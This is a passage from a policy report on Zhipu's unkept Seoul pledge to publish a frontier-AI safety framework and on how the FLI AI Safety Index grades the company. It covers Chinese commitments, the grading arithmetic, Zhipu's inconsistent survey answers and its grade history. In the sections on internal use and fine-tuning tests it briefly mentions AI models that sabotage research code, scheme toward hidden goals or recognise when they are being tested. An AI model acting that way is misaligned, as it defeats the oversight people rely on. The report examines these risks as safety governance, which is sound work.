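| Open release | No separate clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" (I) |

The Chinese text is better in some respects. It calls for a named leader, treats data and infrastructure in more detail, and mentions open-source releases, which matter a great deal for GLM.

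"Risk baselines" are the nearest equivalent to thresholds, but they are much vaguer. The commitments don't tie them to severe risks or ask companies to explain or publish them. A baseline can also mean a minimum standard. The drafters of GB/T 45654-2025 describe their work as setting "safety baselines", so a company could plausibly claim to have met this commitment by adopting the standard's 90% pass rate.

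The alliance may have deliberately left out a promise to halt. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. But Zhipu had already made such a promise in Seoul seven months earlier.

In its Chinese commitments, Zhipu promised to disclose its safety governance measures and to inform the public of potential risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". The GLM-5.3 model card has no safety section. Zhipu might still meet the promise through its service agreements, but it can't use the Chinese commitments as a general excuse for keeping its safety work private.

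CAICT and other members of a Chinese AI safety network released an updated version in Shanghai in July 2025. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds a commitment to international cooperation and asks companies to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" and high-risk situations. It drops the 2024 text's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which was the closest that text came to mentioning loss of control. Despite the word "framework" in its title, it is another list of shared promises and still has no thresholds or halting clause. CAICT said it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice.

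CAICT itself doesn't seem to consider the existing arrangements complete. It wrote in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026) that traditional management mechanisms were hard to adapt to AI and that industry urgently needed a comprehensive, systematic framework for action.

### Why regulation doesn't excuse the missing framework

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that no binding national regulation or standard in China, "whether mandatory or recommended", explicitly addressed frontier AI risks or set out how to assess them. Chinese regulators have broad powers over national security, and they may privately ask Zhipu about biological weapons even without an explicit rule. But they would do so at their own discretion, and the public would still not know what Zhipu considers too dangerous to release.

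Zhipu also chose to make the promise. The Interim Measures were already in place when it signed in May 2024, so it knew it would have to answer to Chinese regulators as well. According to Singer, the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Those companies stayed off the original list, and Zhipu could have too.

Other Chinese companies don't appear to have treated the domestic pledge as a replacement either. 01.ai and MiniMax signed it in December 2024 but still joined the Seoul list two months later. They would have had little reason to join if the domestic pledge had already covered the Seoul commitments. Their example is limited evidence, though, because neither company had published a policy by METR's count.

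FLI's caveat from July 2025 is also out of date. It contrasted China, which had AI regulation, with the United States and United Kingdom, which had none for frontier AI. By the summer of 2026, FLI was comparing companies' practices with laws in California, New York and Illinois, some in force and others due to take effect. These laws require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Zhipu therefore can no longer be excused from publishing on the grounds that it is regulated and American companies are not. The American laws also deal with catastrophic risks more directly than the Chinese ones do.

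The Seoul commitments allowed Zhipu to report to both its regulator and the public. Under their exception for sensitive information, Zhipu could have published its general thresholds and procedures and given the details of its tests to Chinese officials.

Cultural norms may still explain why Zhipu didn't publish a framework, and they are a good reason to be cautious about grades that reward American habits of disclosure. But they are a weaker defence for not keeping a specific promise to publish one.

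### A Chinese framework with thresholds

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a general framework for managing severe risks from advanced models. This weakens any claim by Zhipu that publishing a framework in China is impossible or too risky.

The laboratory then applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which assessed recent models against "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risks. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. This is very close to what Seoul signatories promised in paragraphs II and IV.

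The subject matter is also close. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, strategic deception and AI research that runs without human control. The laboratory released version 1.5 of the risk report in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

The Shanghai framework shows that a Chinese institution can publicly name biological weapons and loss of control as risks, set thresholds for them and say when development should stop. It doesn't prove that a Chinese company could publish its own framework without any downside. A research institute has less to lose than a listed company whose revenue depends on releasing models, writing red lines for the whole industry is easier than promising to cancel one's own product, and METR's list has no Chinese company on it. Zhipu could start from the public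 Shanghai text and add its own thresholds and the name of the person who would decide whether to halt a GLM release.

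## How does the index turn evidence into a grade?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathers the evidence, a small panel of outside experts uses its judgment to give each company a letter grade in six domains, and FLI averages the results. No rule sets how many points a company gains or loses for keeping or breaking a promise, so nobody can say exactly how much Zhipu's missing safety framework lowered its overall grade, which was a D- in July 2026.

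### From evidence to letters

FLI first chooses the companies. For the July 2026 edition, it considered which companies were still investing in frontier systems and the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Zhipu had qualified for the previous edition because it had one of the leaderboard's top ten models in October 2025.

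FLI's staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators. Most of it comes from public sources, such as model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews, benchmark results and news reports. A survey of about 35 questions covers practices that companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and who tests their models before release. Companies may skip any question. FLI emailed the survey on 20 April 2026, and Zhipu was one of the five companies that replied.

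FLI takes some of its material from other organisations, including indicators and evidence from SaferAI for the Safety Frameworks domain. SaferAI is a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of company frameworks, but FLI's own panel scores the domain.

The evidence goes into grading sheets, which fill 85 pages of the July 2026 edition. The sheets define each indicator, explain why it matters and present the evidence for each company, often with links. Every reviewer receives all the sheets but grades only the domains that match their expertise.

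Each domain has a grading scale with a short description for every letter. In the Safety Frameworks domain, a basic framework without clear thresholds gets a C, a weak and vague one gets a D, and an F means "no credible framework". These are absolute standards, so every company could fail. But each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts. One could treat a missing framework as decisive, while another could give the company some credit for having a safety team.

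FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore makes up a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

### How Zhipu's letters add up to a D-

On the US grade-point scale, a plus or minus changes a letter's value by about 0.3 points, so a D- is worth 0.7 and a C- 1.7. The table converts Zhipu's July 2026 letters to points. The last column shows the range of averages that would earn each letter if FLI rounds down.

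| Domain | What it covers | Letter | Points | Possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and outsiders | F | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Current Harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use | C- | 1.7 | 1.70 to 1.99 |
| Safety Frameworks | How the company identifies, limits and governs severe risks | D- | 0.7 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
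| Existential Safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | F | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Governance and Accountability | Legal structure and whistleblower protection | F | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Information Sharing | Transparency, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation | D | 1.0 | 1.00 to 1.29 |
| Average | | F | 0.57 | 0.57 to 1.06 |

The points average 0.57, which is an F, but the published score is 0.88, a D-. The two differ because FLI averages the reviewers' original scores, not the rounded letters. An F in the table could be a unanimous zero or an average of 0.69.

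The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't state its rounding rule, but readers can work it out from the decimal domain scores in the December 2025 edition. Zhipu's were 1.50, 1.00, 0.88, 0.33, 1.08 and 1.92, which average 1.12, the same as its published overall score. The 1.92 is very close to a C, but FLI recorded it as a C-.

Across that edition, all 48 domain letters also match their decimal scores if FLI rounds down, and 21 would have been higher if it had rounded to the nearest letter. Averaging each company's domain scores reproduces its overall score to within 0.01 for all eight companies.

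The July 2026 edition omits the decimal scores for the domains, so readers can no longer repeat the full calculation, but they can still check the rounding rule. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, Zhipu's six letter grades could not have produced an average above about 0.82, which is less than the published 0.88. All nine companies' published scores are higher than the averages of their letter grades, by amounts ranging from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Zhipu.

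Zhipu's large gap means its three Fs weren't all zeros. Even if its other three domains scored at the top of their grade ranges, the three it failed must have averaged at least 0.3. Some reviewers therefore gave Zhipu better than an F in at least one domain it failed overall.

The hidden decimals also determine Zhipu's rank. Zhipu came fifth with 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. Averaging only the letter grades would reverse their order, with Alibaba at 0.68 and Zhipu at 0.57.

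About a third of Zhipu's total comes from Current Harms, the domain least related to its Seoul pledge. Without that domain, Zhipu's average would be around 0.7, on the border between an F and a D-.

### Where the Seoul pledge counts

FLI records Zhipu's signature and missing framework under a separate indicator for the Seoul commitments, one of ten in Information Sharing. If a reviewer gave all ten indicators equal weight, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score.

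The missing document should matter more in Safety Frameworks, because reviewers have very little to grade there without it. On a strict reading of the scale, a company without a framework should get an F. Zhipu got a D- because, according to FLI, reviewers gave it some credit for signing safety commitments and having a dedicated safety team.

The Safety Frameworks sheet groups Zhipu with DeepSeek and Alibaba and lists all three as signatories of the Chinese industry commitments, not the Seoul ones. It mentions Seoul only in the column for Mistral, the other Seoul signatory without a framework, so the promise to halt appears in Mistral's column but not in Zhipu's. The entry for the three Chinese companies is "Not Applicable" in the row on turning risk limits into measurable thresholds.

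Reviewers received all the sheets, so they could find Zhipu's Seoul signature on the Information Sharing sheet. But someone grading Safety Frameworks from the relevant sheet alone would see only the weaker Chinese pledge. It's hard to know whether this omission raised or lowered the grade, because a reviewer who knew about Seoul might have given Zhipu more credit for signing or less for breaking the pledge.

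The grades show no sign of a penalty for the broken pledge. Alibaba never signed the Seoul pledge, yet it received the same grades as Zhipu in both domains, a D- and a D. FLI doesn't tell reviewers whether a company that breaks a pledge should score better or worse than one that never made it. The two companies also differ on other indicators, so their equal grades don't prove that reviewers ignored the pledge.

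Publishing a framework would help Zhipu's grade only modestly. If its framework were as good as Meta's, which earned a C- in July 2026, its Safety Frameworks score would rise by roughly one point. Its overall score would rise by about 0.17 to around 1.05, which is a D.

### What changed between editions

The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies and used a longer, less focused survey. Yoshua Bengio was on its panel but left before the next edition because of other commitments. The table shows how the method has changed since then.

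| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, with DeepSeek added | 8, with Alibaba Cloud added | 9, with Mistral added |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidence collected | 24 March to 24 June 2025 | Up to 8 November 2025 | Up to 3 June 2026 |
| Survey replies | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| Seoul indicator | No | Added | Kept |
| Note on Chinese regulation | No, only a caveat | Added | Kept |
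| Legal and policy benchmarks for reviewers | None | EU AI Code of Practice | EU code and three US state laws |
| Decimal scores for domains | Published | Published | Not published |

In July 2025, before the index had an indicator for the Seoul pledge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested ways Zhipu could improve its score. The first was to publish the framework Zhipu had promised in Seoul.

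That edition also warned that the method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute responded in December 2025 by giving reviewers a note on how China regulates AI. The note distinguishes binding laws from local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance, and the sheets list the relevant provisions for each domain. Reviewers decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel in the same edition.

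The note seems to have influenced the grades. In July 2026, FLI wrote that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If so, some of Zhipu's points are for rules that every Chinese developer has to follow.

These changes make it harder to compare editions. Information Sharing grew from six indicators to ten in December 2025, and Current Harms gained two in July 2026, on safety incidents and military use. A company's score could therefore rise or fall even if its behaviour did not change. Changes to the panel could have the same effect, although four reviewers have served in all three of these editions.

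### What the grades can miss

FLI relies mainly on what companies choose to reveal, and it admits that this makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. Zhipu's F in Risk Assessment could mean that it ran few serious tests, or that it ran serious tests but published little about them. The distinction matters less for the Seoul commitments, because they included a promise to publish.

FLI also can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. This could make a company look better than it is, particularly in the survey, whose answers outsiders often can't check. The index also omits some important practices. For example, it doesn't assess how well a company protects its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

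Chinese companies face further problems. The Future of Life Institute warned in July 2025 that language barriers might affect its assessment of non-English sources, and a note on regulation doesn't solve that. Some indicators also suit Zhipu poorly. For example, one records whether companies have reported on their safety practices through a G7 process. Zhipu's entry reads "No Submission", with a note that the company isn't based in a G7 country.

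The number of reviewers is small. For the December 2025 edition, FLI required at least three grades before publishing a domain score. All eight Current Harms scores in that edition could be averages of exactly three letter grades, although a larger group could have produced the same scores. The July 2026 edition doesn't mention a minimum.

With so few reviewers, small gaps between companies mean very little. If one reviewer had raised one of Alibaba's grades by one step, such as from a D to a D+, Alibaba's overall score would have risen by about 0.01 to 0.02, which could have been enough to match or overtake Zhipu. Zhipu's D- is more secure. If four reviewers had graded each domain, they would have had to lower their grades by a combined total of more than four full letters to turn it into an F.

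FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but it hides how much they disagreed. A domain score of 1.0 could come from three reviewers who all chose a D, or from two who chose an F and one who chose a B. Readers see only anonymous comments, which don't show how many other reviewers agreed.

The published results also contain at least one slip. FLI's July 2026 score table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28, while the text of the results section lists the same score as a C+. The C fits the practice of rounding down.

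### Can a campaigning organisation grade fairly?

FLI campaigns on the same risks it grades companies on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that FLI has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. When the July 2026 edition came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

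FLI chooses the reviewers as well as the indicators. It says it picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but people with no financial stake in a company can still have strong views about the industry. A panel with more sceptics of catastrophic risk might have given higher grades, or put more weight on everyday harms.

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern FLI's own projects. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. It's awkward for a rater to reward companies for supporting its campaign. Zhipu answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, so any bias here favours Zhipu.

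FLI's worldview could most clearly affect the score in the Existential Safety domain, where no company got better than a D+ in July 2026. If readers who find existential dangers far-fetched leave that domain out, Zhipu's average over the other five would be between 0.9 and 1.1, which is still a D- or a low D.

The published evidence sheets answer part of the criticism, because anyone can follow the links, dispute an entry or grade Zhipu themselves. The Seoul entry is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on how worried the reviewers are about AI, and METR's separate count of published policies also leaves Zhipu out. But the sheets can't show why the panel gave a D- to a company with no framework, or whether different experts would have given the same grade.

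Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. Its customers decide how to adapt its open-weight models and can add their own safety controls. The objection could also apply to Zhipu, which releases its weights too. One Current Harms indicator measures whether companies stop users from training safeguards away, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But in the Existential Safety domain, the Future of Life Institute counted releasing weights as support for outside safety research, although two reviewers questioned whether the benefits outweighed the harm. Open weights alone can't explain Mistral's last place, since Zhipu got a C- in Current Harms, where Mistral got an F.

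## What has Zhipu told the index about its own practices?

Zhipu is the only company that has answered the survey for all four editions of the index. In July 2026 it said it had no published safety framework and had not commissioned outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. In both 2025 editions it had said the opposite on both points. Most of its other answers, on subjects such as emergency drills and internal safeguards, are supported only by its own statements.

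### Who answered

Zhipu and xAI filled in the first survey, which had 85 questions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta instead sent links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to share anything. FLI then cut the survey to 34 questions. Only Zhipu, xAI and OpenAI answered it for FLI's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

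Zhipu answered questions for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not reply. Zhipu is still the only Chinese company that has replied for any edition of the index.

Zhipu replied to the 2024 survey but wrote "Not convenient to disclose" eight times, including when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had set a level of risk or capability beyond which it would not release a model's weights. xAI answered that question. Companies that ignored the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, but Zhipu avoided the penalty despite withholding answers.

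The table gives Zhipu's main answers. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the 2024 survey defined as AI that can do most human intellectual tasks.

| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the safety framework | Not asked | "Published & Implementation in progress" | "Published & Implementation in progress" | "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" |
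| Outside tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes, by a NetEase company | Yes, by organisations it would not name | Yes, by CAICT | No |
| Technical safety staff | 50, of whom 48 worked on content | Confidential | 20 to 30 | "10+" |
| Written policy on reporting a model that exceeds the company's risk limit | Not asked | Tell the regulator only | Tell the regulator only | Tell the regulator only |
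| Plan for keeping AGI under control | Blank | Yes, unpublished | "No, but we're working on it" | Yes, unpublished |
| Whistleblowing policy | Comprehensive policy not ticked | "Prefer not to answer" | "Prefer not to answer" | "No changes since last year" |

### The framework that was "published"

Zhipu's answers about its safety framework are the easiest to check, and the two from 2025 look wrong. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute printed Zhipu's claim that it had published a framework, but still advised the company to publish the one it had promised. In December 2025 the institute again recorded the claim and told Zhipu to make its full framework public. There is no sign that Zhipu published a framework and later withdrew it.

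Zhipu may not have meant to mislead anyone. It could have been thinking of an internal document or the Chinese industry commitments. FLI may also have made a clerical error. Its July 2026 survey tables contain at least one, an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that appears under OpenAI as well as Google DeepMind. But FLI would have had to make the same mistake about Zhipu in two consecutive editions.

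The July 2026 answer is accurate, but it isn't a promise to publish, since the "(yet)" is the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) wording. The survey ends with a box for clarifications where Zhipu could have given a publication date, but it left the box blank in all three editions since 2024. xAI was more forthcoming at an early stage. It told FLI in 2024 that it was writing a framework, and it had published one by the end of 2025.

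Zhipu has a policy of notifying the regulator when a certain limit is crossed. The Future of Life Institute ties that limit to the company's own safety framework, but Zhipu hasn't published a framework. Either it has an internal threshold that the public can't see, or nothing would trigger a notification.

Zhipu's 2024 answer to a Future of Life Institute question about risk tolerance suggests what such a threshold might measure. The company gave figures for content security, "Zero bottom line leakage" and a leakage rate of 0.02% for everything else. "Leakage" presumably means forbidden content getting past the filters, so Zhipu would tolerate two failures in 10,000 for less serious material. Many companies offer no numerical limit like this. But the limit suits the content rules that Chinese regulators enforce, and it would not show when a model had become too good at hacking or biology.

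### Testing before release

Zhipu's account of its outside testers has changed in every edition. In 2024 Zhipu named Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology, which also audited its training data. The Future of Life Institute had asked how much access the testers got, but Zhipu gave only the company's name. Zhipu said it had not consulted leading experts on whether its models increased the risk from biological weapons, chemical weapons or AI acting autonomously. It said it had consulted experts for more than 200 hours on manipulation and political influence, and for fewer than 200 hours on cyberattacks.

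In July 2025 Zhipu ticked "Yes" for outside testing but explained that "we intend to share our model with certain independent organizations", which it would not name, although the question was about tests already done. Its other answers described the testing as if it had happened, with more than three weeks of access, no limit on queries, and safety filters switched off. When the Future of Life Institute also asked what testers could publish, Zhipu ticked four arrangements, including publication without its approval and publication after its review. These could apply to different testers, but Zhipu didn't explain which applied to whom.

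By December 2025, Zhipu had told the Future of Life Institute that the ministry think tank CAICT had tested the model for "General Safety Issues". This is an improvement on citing an anonymous tester, but the description is too vague to show that CAICT looked for any of the dangerous capabilities in the question.

Then in July 2026 Zhipu said it had commissioned no such tests. The other four companies that replied to the Future of Life Institute all named outside testers. Zhipu may have stopped using outside testers, or it may have read the question more strictly and decided that a general safety check didn't count. In the second case, its answers could have become more accurate without any change in its practices. The survey also came before the safety evaluation with security partners that Zhipu announced for GLM-5.3 in August.

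Zhipu's answers about fine-tuning matter more because it releases its models' weights. In a fine-tuning test, a developer deliberately trains its model to be good at a dangerous task, such as designing a biological agent, to find out how much harm someone else could do with it. Anyone who downloads a GLM model can try the same thing. In July 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it had run these tests on biological, chemical, cyber, persuasion and political risks before releasing its latest model. But in the same edition of the index, FLI counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as reporting substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks, so it evidently did not consider a list of risk areas sufficient.

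In December 2025 Zhipu appears to have ticked "Comprehensive", which means at least three areas, but selected only one, "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy". In July 2026 it appears to have ticked "Partial" and selected the same area. If so, Zhipu has dropped biological and chemical tests from its answers without explanation, while its models have become much more capable. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 in this way because it keeps that model's weights private. It said it had run the tests for biological and cyber risks on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and published a paper on the results. Zhipu's models need the same tests because their weights are also public.

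### Use inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before releasing it, and it could do damage during that time, for example by sabotaging research code or helping an employee steal data. In July 2025 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal risk management for internal use, though with less demanding requirements than for public release. The risks covered were cyberattacks, AI research by the model, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. xAI said it had no formal requirements for internal use.

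Zhipu also ticked five safeguards. It said it filtered harmful requests, kept records of internal use for at least 30 days, analysed those records for abnormal activity, monitored outputs live so that it could replace suspicious ones, and restricted access to "helpful-only" models. These are versions that haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

In July 2026 Zhipu appears to have given the same answer about risk management but ticked only the first four safeguards. It may have loosened its control over helpful-only models, or it may no longer keep any, and the ticked boxes don't show which. The difference matters because an employee with access to such a model wouldn't need to get around any refusals.

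### Emergencies

The clearest improvement in Zhipu's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is on emergency response. FLI lists five elements: the ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, the ability to quickly restrict what a model can do, a full live drill at least once a year, a written plan with a named commander, and round-the-clock contacts in government. In July 2025 Zhipu reported having everything except the drill. By July 2026 it reported having all five.

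Zhipu's answer about its drill is hard to verify. The Future of Life Institute gave companies a space to link to documents or explain their answers, but Zhipu only ticked the boxes. OpenAI, by contrast, described withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. Zhipu could have described its drill in a sentence or two without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

None of these measures affects copies of GLM that people have already downloaded, and Zhipu didn't say in its answers what it would do about them. Zhipu left blank a 2024 question from the Future of Life Institute about how companies planning to openly release very capable models would stop malicious users from causing major harm.

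### Safety staff and oversight

Zhipu's two figures for safety staff, 50 in 2024 and a little over ten later, count different groups, so they don't show that it cut its safety team. The 2024 figure covered its whole Information Security Center, where 48 people controlled the content that models produced, one monitored networks and one handled compliance. Zhipu also told the Future of Life Institute that it had 50 experts working on the cybersecurity of frontier AI. If these were the same people, it had far fewer security specialists than that answer suggests.

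The 20 to 30 people Zhipu reported in December 2025 included its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it preferred not to say what these people worked on. The July 2026 figure covers only a "Safety Center", and "10+" could mean 11 people or many more. This time Zhipu described the work as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), building filters and controlling safety online. The institute had asked companies to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and Zhipu listed only product safety.

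It is much less clear what those employees can do if they think a model is unsafe. In 2024 Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had no internal body to review decisions about deploying highly capable models, no internal audit of its risk management and no public explanation of its governance. It did have a security committee drawn from its management. These answers are unusually frank, and they bear directly on the Seoul promise to assign roles and responsibilities. The shorter surveys since then haven't included these questions, so Zhipu may have set up such bodies without telling anyone.

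Zhipu has told the index almost nothing about whistleblowing since 2024. That year it said that current and former employees could raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation through a verifiably anonymous process, but it did not tick the box for a comprehensive whistleblower policy. In both 2025 editions it declined to answer, which let it skip the rest of the whistleblowing section.

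Zhipu's latest reply, "No changes since last year", therefore refers to a refusal to answer. Google DeepMind chose the same option, but it had answered the questions in detail the year before. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu and advised it to set up and publicise a policy. If the anonymous process from 2024 still exists, Zhipu could easily respond by publishing a description of it.

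### Plans for AGI and Zhang Peng's signature

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it had an internal plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable. It would not release the plan because its models had "not yet reached the level of AGI". Five months later it said it had no plan but was working on one. The institute listed this among "promising signs of improvement" from the lower-scoring companies, even though Zhipu had claimed in the previous edition to have a finished plan. In July 2026 Zhipu again said it had an internal plan, which it had not published because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were uncertain.

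Neither reason is very convincing. A plan for controlling AGI is most useful before AGI exists, and uncertainty is a reason to let other researchers look for mistakes. The changes also make it hard to know what Zhipu means by a plan.

Zhipu's leaders have been more willing to speak publicly about extreme risks. In 2024 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for red lines that AI development should not cross. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. The Future of Life Institute noted that Zhang was the only industry representative among the Chinese signatories. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, signed another statement from the dialogues that year, which warned that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time.

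Zhang went further when he signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute recorded his signature as evidence that Zhipu's leadership was engaging more actively with extreme risks, but added that the company's official communications still didn't discuss those risks.

FLI named Zhipu among the companies whose leaders had spoken more explicitly about existential risk but had not followed up with quantitative safety plans or credible internal controls. It advised every company either to present a credible plan for controlling AGI and superintelligence or to make clear that it did not intend to build them. By signing, Zhang did neither. In 2024 Zhipu listed AGI among its goals and left blank a question about whether it would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high. It had promised in Seoul months earlier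 to halt in extreme cases, so it should have had an answer.

### What reviewers credited

Some of Zhipu's survey answers reflected well on it in the index. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that only Anthropic and Zhipu kept users' conversations out of training by default. The grading sheet cites the survey as its source for the claim about Zhipu. FLI also noted Zhipu's claim that it watermarked everything its models generated, but said the company did not seem to document this on its website.

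In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with "a meaningful step toward external oversight", noting that the company let outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and was willing to defer to the authorities in an emergency. Letting evaluators publish means much less now that Zhipu says it commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited Zhipu with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", measures against threats from internal deployment, and greater transparency than its Chinese peers. The first two closely match boxes that Zhipu ticked. The third is easier to defend, since Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't reply. The institute also praised "some proactive safety research built into products", but advised Zhipu to move towards proactive safety research. Zhipu described its Safety Center as working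 on filters and jailbreaks but not on controlling much more capable systems, so both comments could be fair.

### Telling a rater and telling the public

FLI publishes all the survey answers, including Zhipu's admission that it has no published framework (page 121 of the July 2026 edition). Zhipu ticked boxes to say that it has an emergency plan and a notification policy, but it hasn't published either, so readers can't judge whether the plan's trigger is sensible or check whether the notification policy covers biological weapons.

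The answers also don't bind Zhipu to anything. It could claim to have a plan for AGI in one edition, say it had none in the next and claim one again in the third without explaining the changes. Under the Seoul text, it would have to explain such changes if it made them to a published framework.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in its survey that it had a written notification policy, a formal emergency plan and an internal plan for AGI. That disclosure can still put pressure on the company, which could publish the documents with the sensitive details removed, as the Seoul text allows. They wouldn't amount to a safety framework without thresholds and a promise to stop, but they would let outsiders test some of what Zhipu has said about itself.

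## What grades has Zhipu received, and why did they change?

Zhipu's overall grade in the index went from D to F, back to D and then to D-. Other companies' grades moved in similar ways, so most of this movement seems to come from changes in the panel, the evidence and the indicators. The clearest exception is the C- for Current Harms in July 2026, which followed good benchmark results for a newer model. The table gives Zhipu's full record, with domain scores in brackets where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published them.

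| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D | F | D | D- |
| Overall score | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Rank | 4th of 6 | 6th of 7 | 5th of 8 | 5th of 9 |
| Model | GLM-4 | GLM-4 | GLM-4.6 | GLM-5, with benchmark results for GLM-5.1 |
| Risk Assessment | D+ (1.55) | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | F |
| Current Harms | D+ (1.50) | D (1.00) | D (1.00) | C- |
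| Safety Frameworks | F (0.35) | F (0.00) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Existential Safety | F (0.00) | F (0.00) | F (0.33) | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D (1.18) | D+ (1.35) | D (1.08) | F |
| Information Sharing | C (2.17) | D (1.00) | C- (1.92) | D |

The July 2026 edition was still the latest on FLI's website in early December. It covers evidence only up to 3 June, so no grade yet reflects the delay to GLM-5.3.

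### December 2024: a D before the deadline

Zhipu came fourth in the first edition, ahead of xAI and Meta. Its best grade was a C for transparency, where it scored 2.17, well above Anthropic's 1.63. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers were concerned about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lobbying against safety laws. Zhipu avoided both that criticism and the penalty for ignoring the survey.

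Zhipu's D+ for Risk Assessment was based partly on its own account of its work. In the grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute credited it with testing GLM-4 for cyberattack and manipulation skills, but not for biological risks, autonomy or scheming. Zhipu said in the survey that it forecast dangerous capabilities before training a model, and that independent experts assessed risks through a Delphi process, in which they revise their estimates over several rounds. Reviewers found Zhipu's risk assessment less comprehensive than that of the leading companies.

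The Future of Life Institute noted that Zhipu complied with Chinese safety regulations and shared risk data with the authorities, but that its own governance mechanisms were limited in scope and transparency. Zhipu got an F for Safety Frameworks, with a score of 0.35. Meta and xAI got the same score. All three had signed the Seoul pledge but had not yet published a framework. The deadline was still two months away, so none of them had broken the pledge.

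In that edition, the panel called for outside checks on risk assessments and on compliance with safety frameworks across the industry, rather than listing recommendations for each company.

### July 2025: an F for the same model

Seven months later, Zhipu's score had almost halved, although the Future of Life Institute again listed its model as GLM-4. Its scores for Risk Assessment and Information Sharing each fell by about 1.2 points, which together lowered the overall score by 0.4.

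The Risk Assessment grade probably fell because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) changed what counted as evidence. In December 2024, FLI accepted Zhipu's survey answers and a paper on GLM-4 as evidence of cyber and manipulation tests. In July 2025, it drew its evidence on dangerous-capability tests from model cards, including published results and methods, so it entered "None" for Zhipu under biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and AI research. Zhipu still claimed in the survey to have run such tests, so the lower grade doesn't show that it was testing less, only that it had published little that outsiders could check.

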